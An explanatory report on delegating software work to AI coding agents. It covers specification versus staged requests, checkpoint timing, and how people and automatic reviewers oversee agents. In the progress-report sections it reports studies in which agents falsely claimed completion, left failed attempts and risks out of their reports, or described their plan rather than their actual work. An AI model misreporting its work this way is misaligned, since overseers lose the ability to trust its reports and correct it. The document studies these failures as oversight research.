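Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, applied the theory of incomplete contracts to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). A designer often trains an AI system with a reward, a score meant to represent what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared gaps in the reward to gaps in a contract. In both cases, people fail to foresee some situations and can't express everything they care about in measurable terms.

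Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its way and the reward doesn't depend on the vase, the robot may knock it over. A human worker would walk around it, even if her contract didn't mention vases. Law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract, and she knows roughly what they are. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that researchers try to build AI systems that can fill gaps in their instructions in the same way.

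An agent with this ability would probably not offer appointments on a public holiday. But some clinics open on holidays, so the agent should write down its assumption where the manager can easily see and correct it.

Custom can supply only terms that people already expect. The agent would not have learned from it about the slot with any doctor. Human workers also respect unwritten terms partly because they could lose their jobs for ignoring them. The 2018 paper proposed a research programme and didn't test whether a machine would follow such terms without that threat.

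### Proposed contracts and protocols for agents

More recent proposals let software enforce parts of a contract. *Agent Contracts* (2026) would give each agent a formal contract that specifies its inputs, outputs, success criteria, time limit and budget for resources such as computing. If the agent delegates work to other agents, their budgets have to fit within its own. Limits like these give the agent a clear point at which to return to the user for a decision, but they don't replace a record of changes.

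*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "contract-first decomposition", in which one party delegates a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If the task is too vague or too hard to check, the delegating party divides it into smaller tasks. This suits the confirmation e-mail, since someone can check whether it arrived. It suits emergent requirements less well, because the manager can't write an acceptance test for something she hasn't thought of. For those parts of the page, the contract could name the person who decides and specify when she will look at a draft.

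The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different companies exchange tasks. An agent can pause a task to ask for more information, but nobody can reopen a task once it is complete. A request to refine the result starts a new task linked to the old one. This keeps the record of the finished task intact, but the agents have to work out whether each new task is a small revision or a new job.

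Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, comes closest to a signed change order. When the user is present, she approves the exact items and price with a digital signature before the agent pays. If the price then rises, the agent has to ask her again because her signature doesn't cover the new amount. The clinic manager could sign a change to the slot length in the same way, since twenty minutes is as definite as a price. A signature would help less with a requirement such as "patients should find the page easy to use", because the manager and the agent could still disagree about what it means.

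## Full specification or staged requests: what the experiments found

Bajari and Tadelis's model favours starting from a rough design when changes are easy to agree on, but it doesn't predict whether the finished work will be better. Researchers have tested this with teams of programmers since the 1980s, and more recently with agents.

### Seven student teams and one program

In 1982, seven teams of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had ten weeks to write the same program, which estimated the cost of software projects. Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt reported the results in *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984). Four teams had to specify first, with a requirements specification due in week 3 and a design specification in week 6. The other three wrote neither document but had to demonstrate a prototype in week 5. The researchers rated each finished program from 0 to 10 on four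 qualities.

Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the averages and add two Danish teams that combined the two approaches in 1990.

| Team average | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) | Mixed (2 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Functionality | 6.08 | 4.78 | 7.17 |
| Robustness | 5.13 | 3.89 | 7.84 |
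| Ease of use | 3.25 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Ease of learning | 3.71 | 4.89 | 6.00 |
| Months of experience with the programming language | 7 | 18 | 11 |

The prototyping teams wrote about 40 percent less code in about 45 percent less time than the teams that worked from specifications, yet their programs got almost the same total rating. The prototyped programs were easier to learn and use, but they did less and protected less well against crashes and lost data.

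The specifying and prototyping teams both wrote about six lines of code an hour, so the prototyping teams saved time by building less. One reason, according to Kwan and Berry in *Specify First or Build First?*, is that a specifying team would readily accept a proposed feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would promise it only if there was time.

The prototyping teams also had advantages unrelated to the method. They had more than twice as much experience with Pascal, the language of the program. They were also smaller, with seven members in three teams, compared with eleven in four. Prototyping took about 139 hours per person instead of 212, a reduction of 34 percent rather than 45.

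The task also suited prototyping, because about 70 percent of the code dealt with the user interface and only 5 to 7 percent with the cost calculations, which followed a published model. The booking page has requirements for both its interface and its underlying logic. The clinic manager would notice an awkward calendar in a prototype, but probably wouldn't notice that two patients can get the same slot by booking at the same moment.

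### What later studies of human teams add

Prototyping also did better in further experiments with student teams, published in 1992. The prototyped programs took less effort, had fewer reported defects and pleased the customer more, though success depended heavily on how well the teams managed the process.

The two Danish teams followed Boehm's spiral model, in which a team repeatedly looks for its biggest risks and chooses how to reduce them. It might build a prototype to settle an uncertain screen layout, or write a specification for a complicated calculation. These teams got the highest average ratings on all four qualities. But they worked more than twice as many hours as the prototyping teams, and had better computers and fewer other courses. Two of the three people who rated their programs had supervised the teams. Mathiassen and colleagues call the findings "not conclusive".

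Repeated attempts can help by themselves. *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints* (Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer, 2009) reports an experiment in which people who made several versions of a design under a tight time limit did better than people who didn't. Beginners who made several versions did as well as experienced people who made only one. A fair comparison of full specification with staged work therefore has to allow both the same number of attempts.

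The other studies in Kwan and Berry's survey support both approaches. Among 25 NASA projects, those that spent a larger share of their budget on studying the problem tended to have smaller cost overruns. Overruns reached 165 percent when the study took 4 percent of the development cost and were as low as 20 percent when the study took 23 percent. Early study may have prevented errors, or it may only have led to more realistic budgets. In a survey of 29 software projects from 2000 and 2001, early prototypes were associated with higher productivity and fewer defects. Complete requirements specifications were also associated with higher productivity, but that link disappeared when the researchers accounted for other practices.

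A student writing a drawing program for Berry had planned to spend two months on the requirements. Berry kept asking for more work on them, so she spent nearly five months on eleven versions of the user's manual, which served as the specification. She still finished in the planned ten months because coding and testing took much less time than she had expected. However, Berry knew unusually well what he wanted because he had already used prototypes by earlier students.

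The controlled experiments are too small to settle the question. Kwan and Berry cite a 1965 experiment in which one experienced programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience. With differences that large, one exceptional student could determine the result of a comparison between four teams and three.

### Specification-driven development with agents

Some developers now use an approach they call specification-driven development. The agent expands a short request into written requirements, and the user corrects them. The agent then writes a design and a list of tasks before it writes any code.

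The main argument for this approach is that an agent can draft in minutes what took the student teams weeks. The manager can change "thirty minutes" to "twenty" on a page of text before the number reaches the database, the calendar and the reminders. The document also remains after a session ends, which could have helped the BOBA-Bench agent that failed to identify a feature as its own work.

One objection is that the user has to check pages of text she didn't write. If she skims them, the agent may treat its own guesses as requirements she has approved. Another is that an agent can add sentences to a specification even more easily than a student can, which may lead to the same oversized programs. The manager would also be unlikely to think of the slot with any doctor while reading a document.

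Defenders of the approach can answer the last objection by letting the specification change after each draft of the page. The approach then becomes a form of staged work, and it differs from prototyping mainly in that somebody keeps the written requirements up to date.

### Two agent experiments with opposite results

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, gave agents 75 programming tasks from three existing benchmarks under two conditions. In one, the agent received the complete specification and worked alone. In the other, a language model played a user who began with a brief request, reviewed the agent's plan and code, and gradually revealed the remaining requirements. The researchers modelled this user on the "expert nitpickers" in SWE-chat, who send short, exact corrections. The final code had to pass the original benchmark's checks in both conditions.

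| Model | Solved with full specification | Solved with simulated user | Cost per attempt, full specification | Cost per attempt, simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 | $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 | $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 | $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | $2.96 | $6.10 |

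With the simulated user, the two best models solved about half as many tasks at two to three and a half times the cost. Sonnet's small drop could be due to chance.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*. Their benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks, each with two to eight stages that extend an existing software project. In one task, the user asks for a menu for adding connected shapes in a drawing program, and later asks for the connecting lines to follow a shape when someone drags it.

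Twelve models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the agent got all the requirements at the start and had one session to meet them. In the second, it got them in stages and kept its code and the conversation from one stage to the next. The third added failure reports, and the agent had up to two chances per stage to repair the code. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the final code met every requirement without breaking what the project could already do.

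| Condition | Average of 12 models | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | Grok 4.6 | Hy3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 40.3 | 59.0 | 39.3 | 27.9 | 21.3 |
| Staged requests | 51.6 | 68.9 | 54.1 | 37.7 | 32.8 |
| Staged requests with corrections | 64.1 | 72.1 | 70.5 | 63.9 | 36.1 |

All twelve models did better with staged requests than with the full specification at the start, and better still with corrections. The corrections increased token use by 47.2 percent, but because they also raised the success rate, the tokens used per completed task rose by only about 18.5 percent (1.472 ÷ (64.1 ÷ 51.6) = 1.185). The user would also have had to make an average of 2.27 further requests and 2.35 corrections per task.

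Agents rarely fixed everything right after a failure report. Of the stages that failed their first check and received corrections, 15.4 percent met all their requirements within two attempts. The final success rate rose by much more than this figure would suggest, so some agents probably finished the repair during a later stage.

In 75.3 percent of the failed runs, agents also either skipped testing what the user would do or tested a substitute for it. The booking agent would make this mistake if it tested the function that writes the confirmation e-mail but never made a booking.

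### How the designs differ

The two experiments tested different models, and FeatureLoop's were newer. This difference probably doesn't explain the opposite results, because even Hy3, the weakest model in FeatureLoop, did better with staged requests. The experiments' designs differ in more important ways.

| | SWE-INTERACT | FeatureLoop |
|---|---|---|
| First request | The whole job, described briefly | Usually one part of the job |
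| Later requests | The simulated user chooses and words them | A program sends them in a fixed order and leaves out what already works |
| End of the work | The agent decides when to submit | The program continues to the last stage |
| Detection of failures | The simulated user reads the code but can't run it | Tests run at every stage, and the third condition reports failures to the agent |

An agent that submits early never receives the remaining requirements. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted after the first correction, which probably explains much of its drop in performance. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 generally continued until the user had revealed every requirement. Their final code addressed more than 90 percent of the task's goals on average, according to a model that compared it with a checklist, but they solved only half as many tasks as they had with the full specification.

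Having to draw out the requirements explains only part of that loss. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral simulated user, who gave requirements more readily when asked. GPT-5.5 solved 29.3 percent of the tasks with the neutral user and 25.3 percent with the nitpicker, when the same model played both users. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 29.3 and 22.7 percent. With the neutral user, GPT-5.5 regained 4 of the 23 points it had lost, and Opus regained 7 of the 28.

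Some of the remaining loss may come from how the simulated user words the requests. Tests often call a function by its exact name, and a simulated user who restates a specification can omit or delay such details. When a model classified the reasons for failed attempts, about 12 percent of its labels were for necessary requirements that the user had never mentioned. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third.

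In FeatureLoop, failure reports added 12.5 percentage points to the agents' success rate. But staging had already added 11.3 points without them, so the reports can't explain why staging helped in one experiment and hurt in the other.

A bigger problem with Feng and colleagues' comparison is that the agents had unequal numbers of attempts. An agent with the full specification responded once, while an agent with staged requests responded more than three times on average, and each further response gave it another chance to notice an earlier mistake. The researchers didn't give the agent with the full specification the same number of turns to check its work, so the 11.3-point difference could come from the staging, the extra turns or both.

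In *UserSWE*, Wu and colleagues ran tests after every turn of an agent's conversation with a simulated developer, who described a bug. The best score rose from 31.9 percent of the 72 tasks after one turn (Claude Fable 5.1) to 81.9 percent after eight (GPT-6 Astra). The later turns also brought new information, so extra attempts explain only part of the rise. In SWE-INTERACT, agents still did poorly with about seven messages per task, and most took at least three times as many steps as they did when working alone.

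### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Both experiments measured how well agents worked with simulated users, and real users might have asked for different things. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated users more realistic by basing each one on a recorded session. They turned 109 of 11,260 sessions into tasks and had a model play each user, given the original user's aims and the circumstances in which that user had spoken up. After each of the agent's turns, the model either sends a message or stays silent.

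Four people then compared pairs of conversations, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and had to pick the real one. They were wrong in 46 percent of 312 judgments, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

A simulated user's messages can sound real without asking for what the original user wanted. In SWE-Together's own checks, the simulated user expressed only 71 to 74 percent of the original user's requests, weighted by importance. It also can't see the screen, so it can't react to a page as the clinic manager did.

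Better models needed less correction from this user. Opus 4.8 solved 63 percent of the tasks with 1.38 corrections per task, counting a hint as a fifth of a correction. MiniMax-2.7 solved 40 percent with 2.17. But SWE-Together didn't test models with a full specification, so it can't show whether that works better than staged requests.

Kim and colleagues compared their own simulated user, SWE-WhatIf, with the other two on 89 recorded sessions. Each one wrote a reply at points where the real user had replied, and a model scored the similarity of the two replies from 0 to 100. They also replayed whole sessions with new agents and counted the replays that contained at least one of four kinds of error.

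| Measure | SWE-WhatIf | SWE-Together | SWE-INTERACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a single reply | 53.2 | 51.3 | 35.0 |
| Similarity of three replies in a row | 44.9 | 40.4 | 31.4 |
| Asked for something too early | 33.1% | 12.9% | 53.4% |
| Asked for work the real user never wanted | 52.2% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Let the agent continue where the real user stepped in | 5.6% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Left out a request that still applied | 21.3% | 35.4% | 23.6% |

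SWE-INTERACT's user resembled the real users least and often asked for extra work, such as another review of the changes. SWE-Together's user tended to be too passive. This user usually accepted the result or told the new agent to continue when the agent did something that the recording didn't cover.

In another test, the researchers told one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and a second agent to avoid them. With a good simulated user, the second agent should score higher on a measure that combines success with the number of messages the user had to send. With SWE-WhatIf's simulated user, it scored higher in 66.3 percent of comparisons, but with SWE-INTERACT's it did so in only 50.6 percent, which is no better than chance.

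These results come from SWE-WhatIf, which had to adapt SWE-INTERACT's simulated user to recorded sessions and run it on a different model. The simulated user may behave better on the tasks it was built for. Even on those tasks, though, Opus 4.8 solved 22.7 percent when Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7 percent when GPT-5.5 did. This 8-point difference is a third of Opus 4.8's drop in the main comparison, but it amounts to only six tasks and could partly be chance.

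In SWE-WhatIf, sixteen people who use coding agents read replies from simulated versions of themselves. They said 49 percent of the replies sounded like them, 38 percent partly did and 13 percent did not.

Kim and colleagues also found signs that the better approach may depend on the model. Among five models, GPT-6 Sol ranked first when the opening request was detailed, and Claude Opus 5.5 when it was brief. But the two groups had only 26 and 32 tasks, and each model attempted each task once, so the order could easily change.

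### Requirements that nobody could have specified

All of these simulated users work from requirements that somebody wrote down or extracted beforehand. SWE-WhatIf's user, for example, never asks for anything the real user didn't ask for in the recording. In FeatureLoop, the list of requirements grows from stage to stage, but the researchers had fixed the final list before the agent began. These experiments therefore mainly test the effect of disclosing existing requirements, rather than how agents handle requirements that emerge during the work.

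The agent with the full specification has an unrealistic advantage, because it gets requirements at the start that depend on information found later. In FeatureLoop, 85 of the 147 groups of requirements that came after the first stage depended on information or discoveries that weren't available earlier in the conversation. A full specification of the booking page would likewise have included the slot with any doctor, which the manager couldn't have written down before she saw the calendars. Staged requests did better in FeatureLoop despite this disadvantage, which makes the result more impressive, provided the extra turns don't explain it.

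SWE-INTERACT's result is also less discouraging for staged requests than it looks, because only users who can write a full specification can get the 50 percent success rate that comes with one. For other users, the alternative to staging requests is to let the agent work alone from a brief request, and SWE-INTERACT didn't measure how well that works.

The experiments did measure how much of the missing specification agents could work out. Some models' first plans covered more than 80 percent of the task's goals, even though the models had seen only the user's brief request and the existing code. On a task to import author records into a library catalogue, GPT-5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19. The model that graded the plans seems to have scored them more leniently than finished code. The existing code also contained clues to what the user wanted, whereas the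 clinic's computers may hold no sign that some patients don't mind which doctor they see.

### A possible explanation and how to test it

The most plausible reason for the conflict is that the two experiments staged the work differently. In FeatureLoop, the code had to pass an average of 1.15 groups of tests at the first stage and 4.11 at the last. The agent usually got one clearly described part, built it and then extended it. In SWE-INTERACT, the first request described the whole job vaguely, so the agent had to guess the details and then rework its guesses as the user corrected them.

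In one SWE-INTERACT task, for example, the user asked for a way to carry several independent data streams over one network connection and told the agent to use its judgment on the internal structure. After the agent built this, the user specified the exact settings, counters and function names it should have used. This resembles the premature answers that Laban and Hayashi observed.

Under the FeatureLoop approach, the user would build the booking page by asking for a list of doctors with their free half-hour slots, then for the confirmation e-mail, and then for cancellations. Under the SWE-INTERACT approach, the user would ask for "an online booking page" and then correct whatever the agent had assumed. Both approaches are staged, but only the second makes the agent build things the user could have ruled out beforehand.

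This explanation is an inference from the designs, and neither experiment tested it. Researchers could do so by giving the same tasks to the same models under four conditions:

| Condition | First message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| A | The full specification | None |
| B | The full specification | Three requests to check the work against it |
| C | One part of the job, fully specified | The other three parts, one at a time |
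| D | The whole job in one vague sentence | The full details in three messages |

If B did as well as C, the extra turns would be enough to explain FeatureLoop's gain. If C did better than B, that would mean dividing the work helps by itself. If D did much worse than C, that would mean it matters whether the agent starts with a clear part or a vague whole, since the agent gets the same information in the same number of messages in C and D.

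A program would have to send every message in the original wording and decide when the work ends. The researchers could then repeat D with a simulated user who rewords the requirements, to measure how much the rewording lowers performance. They could also add failure reports to B, C and D to see whether the reports help more when the work is staged.

Testing emergent requirements would take real users with their own projects. Each person could commission two similar programs in random order, one from a full specification and one in stages, with the same total time for writing requests and reviewing results. After using both programs for a few weeks, participants would judge them by what they wanted by then, because a list written at the start would leave out anything they discovered along the way. Since each person would try both approaches, differences in skill would distort the comparison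 less than they could have with the seven student teams.

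## How often an agent should stop and show its work

Anyone who releases work in stages has to decide how long each stage should last. In FeatureLoop, a program decided this for the user. The clinic manager has to choose for herself whether to look at the booking page every hour, once at midday or only when the agent has finished. These planned looks, or checkpoints, take up her time, but without them the agent may spend hours on something she doesn't want.

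### A simple rule for the interval

This calculation illustrates how the two costs trade off, but it is not a published rule for agents. Suppose a checkpoint costs c dollars of the manager's time and the agent works for τ hours between checkpoints. The agent goes off course λ times an hour on average, and an hour of work in the wrong direction costs w dollars.

Checkpoints then cost c/τ per hour. In each interval, the agent goes off course λτ times on average. This can happen at any moment, so on average it happens halfway through and the agent wastes the remaining τ/2 hours. The waste comes to λτ × τ/2 × w dollars per interval, which is λwτ/2 per hour. Altogether,

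hourly cost = c/τ + λwτ/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where its slope, −c/τ² + λw/2, is zero, which gives

τ = √(2c ÷ (λw))

Suppose a checkpoint costs $20 and the agent goes off course once every ten hours, so λ is 0.1 per hour. If a wasted hour costs $10, the best interval is √40, or about 6.3 hours. If a wasted hour costs $40, perhaps because the receptionist is waiting for the page, the best interval falls to √10, or about 3.2 hours.

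| Checkpoint every | Hourly cost if a wasted hour costs $10 | Hourly cost if a wasted hour costs $40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $20.50 | $22.00 |
| 3.2 hours | $7.85 | $12.65 |
| 6.3 hours | $6.32 | $15.77 |
| 12 hours | $7.67 | $25.67 |

The manager can only guess how often the agent will go off course, but a rough guess is enough. Misjudging λ by a factor of four makes the interval twice or half as long as the best one, which raises the cost by only 25 percent. The formula slightly overstates the waste, because work that is already off course can't go off course again. An exact calculation gives intervals of 8.2 and 3.6 hours, but using them would lower the hourly cost by less than 3 percent.

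Engineers use the same formula to decide how often a long computation should save its state, so that a crash doesn't force it to start again. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, showed that the best interval is roughly

√(2 × time needed to save × average time between failures)

His example was an IBM computer that took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 14.7 hours, which gave an interval of 21 minutes between saves. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used his result ever since. The formulas match because the average loss is half an interval in both cases. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, and an agent's mistake spoils the work from then until the next checkpoint.

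### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that the harm from a mistake grows over time. If the agent texts 400 patients the wrong address, all the harm happens at once, so it should ask before sending the messages, even if the manager looked at the page five minutes ago. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's public programming interface, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgments, often without knowing the context of an action. An agent that only sends messages would have to stop constantly, so its user might approve the messages in batches.

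The rule also treats the cost of a checkpoint as fixed, although a review takes longer when there is more to look at. Suppose the cost is a + bτ, where a covers the interruption itself and b is the cost of reviewing an hour's work. The hourly cost becomes

a/τ + b + λwτ/2

The manager pays b for every hour of work however she divides it up, so only a affects the best interval. If $5 of her $20 is for the interruption and $15 is for reading the changes, the best interval in the first example is √10, or 3.2 hours, instead of 6.3. If she puts the whole $20 into the formula, she will check too rarely. The interval should be shorter still if the cost of a review grows faster than the amount of work it covers, for instance because she has to compare each new part with all the earlier ones.

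Emergent requirements don't fit the rule. The agent didn't make a mistake by leaving out the slot with any doctor, and more frequent checkpoints wouldn't have revealed this requirement unless the manager had something to try. She should therefore see the page as soon as she can use part of it, whatever the formula gives. She should see the plan even earlier, because a missing goal does much of its harm in the first few steps. The rule is more useful later, when the agent is extending something she has already seen.

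### What an interruption costs a person

How disruptive an interruption is depends partly on its timing. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) had 16 students edit documents, summarise news clips and search for publications. During some tasks, a news item filled the screen and the students had to choose a headline for it. The researchers timed some of these interruptions to fall between two steps, such as just after a student had corrected a word, and others in the middle of a step.

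Students rated their annoyance 56 percent higher when the interruption came in the middle of a step, and they found the software less respectful of their work. Interruptions between steps weren't reliably more annoying than no interruption. Timing didn't measurably change how long the tasks took. Some of the annoyance, though, came from the mid-step interruptions covering the news clip students were trying to watch.

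In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, most of them students, to answer e-mails as a company's human resources manager. Someone playing their supervisor contacted them about every two minutes with a question, either about staff or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
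|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for 12 e-mails, without the interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Stress (scale of 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (scale of 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People worked faster when the supervisor kept interrupting them, and they made no more mistakes, though their e-mails were slightly shorter. They also reported more stress, frustration and effort. Questions related to the task were no less stressful than unrelated ones. Mark and colleagues think people hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose, but didn't know whether anyone could keep this up for longer than the experiment.

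The manager will therefore underestimate c if she counts only lost minutes. The interruptions in both experiments were also much smaller than a review of several hours' work, which would require her to recall the details of the task. An agent can reduce c by delaying a checkpoint until she is between patients and, in the meantime, working on parts that don't depend on her answer.

### What to show at a checkpoint

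Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how users and Claude Code divided decisions in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. Claude made the other 30 percent or so of the decisions about what to do, and a checkpoint should show these to the user. The shares are approximate because a model sorted the decisions.

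| What the agent shows | When it can show it | What the manager can discover | What she will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | Before it writes any code | A wrong goal, or an addition she doesn't want, such as card payments | How the page feels to use |
| A list of assumptions | Before it writes any code, and after each stage | Facts she never mentioned, such as the Wednesday closing | Assumptions the agent doesn't know it has made |
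| A running slice | As soon as one booking works | Requirements she hadn't thought of, such as the slot with any doctor | Faults in cases she doesn't try |
| Test results | After every change | Regressions, such as the missing confirmation e-mail | Anything the tests don't cover |

A running slice is a small part of the product that works from beginning to end. For the booking page, it could be one doctor's calendar for one day, with a form and a real confirmation e-mail. The manager would probably learn less from a finished calendar that can't take a booking, although it might look more impressive.

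The list of assumptions takes the least effort of the four. The manager could have read "The clinic is open from Monday to Friday, nine to five" in a few seconds and would have corrected it at once. The list should be short and contain only assumptions that would cause serious problems if they were wrong. Test results are more informative when someone other than the agent has chosen the tests, since even one outside message that something has failed helps agents repair their work.

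### Whether agents know how far they have got

An agent could also choose its own checkpoints, for example by stopping when the page is half finished. It would have to judge its progress correctly. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested this ability in simulated customer service for a phone company. The agent had to end every message to the customer with a label for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers worked out the correct label from the state of the simulated system.

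Of the eleven models that ran the full test, four nearly always left the label out. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the correct label more than 90 percent of the time before they acted and almost 90 percent after they finished, but only 6 to 12 percent in between. The first stage was easier because either of the first two labels counted as correct. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong labels there were for an earlier stage, and the rest were for a completed task.

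GPT-6 Astra had a different weakness. When the researchers ignored a formatting error, it named the correct stage every time in the middle of a task but only 48.1 percent of the time after the task was complete. Whenever it was wrong then, it named an earlier stage. It may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved, which would be sensible even though it counted as an error.

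The models' reports also changed for reasons unrelated to progress. In scripted tasks, the researchers took away a tool that the model still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent across nine models, although nobody had done that step. A booking agent that hands the reminders over to a second agent might likewise report that the page is finished.

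Customer service with one-word labels is very different from an afternoon of programming, and a fuller report might be more accurate. Still, the results are a good reason not to let the agent's own estimate decide when the manager sees the page. The harness can instead trigger a checkpoint when something measurable happens, such as the first successful test booking.

### What an agent's report leaves out

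Even an honest report can omit what the user needs. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with the full record of their work on 37 coding tasks, using 4,799 questions about the state of the work. Readers could answer 92.7 percent of the questions from the full record but only 52.0 percent from the reports. The missing information included failed attempts, workarounds and unresolved risks. When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6 percent of the questions correctly. A manager who thinks to ask "What did you try that didn't work?" may therefore learn more than she would by rereading the report.

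*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 real sessions and found that agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven. That isn't a fault in itself, since few people want to read about every file an agent opened. More worryingly, the reports were just as sparse in sessions that later needed human correction, so users couldn't tell from a sparse report that something had gone wrong. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done. A manager who has approved a plan should therefore compare it with the work itself as well as with the report.

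Incomplete reports also shorten the best interval between checkpoints. If a checkpoint has only an even chance of revealing a mistake, the average mistake lasts for one and a half intervals instead of half of one. The best interval in the first example then falls from 6.3 to 3.7 hours. This assumes that each checkpoint gives her a fresh chance to find the mistake. If she relies on reports that never mention it, she can check every hour and still miss it, so she would gain more from trying the page herself.

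### How closely developers watch their agents

In May 2026, more than 70 percent of people using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. But the median turn in Anthropic's February study of Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran longer than about 45 minutes.

As Claude Code users gained experience, they approved fewer actions but interrupted more. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people who had used it about 750 times. Interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 percent of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Users who approve each action have less reason to interrupt, so the higher rate doesn't prove that experienced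 users watch more closely.

Claude also classified the reasons for the interruptions. In 32 percent of cases, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent they found Claude slow or excessive. They changed their requirements in only 5 percent. When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent), which is much like a checkpoint.

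A permission prompt only lets the user allow or refuse a particular command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these prompts but rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans. The high approval rate is partly expected, because most commands are harmless. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

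The testers were working in an artificial project with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, the decline within sessions should worry anyone using the interval rule, which depends on people reviewing as carefully at the fiftieth stop as at the first.

OpenAI has made a similar change in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that judges any action outside the area where Codex may work freely. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions, 720 would have required the user's approval under the old system. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, which left three for the user. In tests with invented cases of agents going too far,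 the reviewer stopped 90.3 percent.

Both reviewers mainly look for dangerous actions, such as deleting data or leaking secrets. Either one could approve code for card payments that the manager never asked for, because writing it in the project's own files harms nothing. An automatic reviewer can spare her most permission prompts, but she still has to look at the plan and try the page to decide whether it is what she wants.
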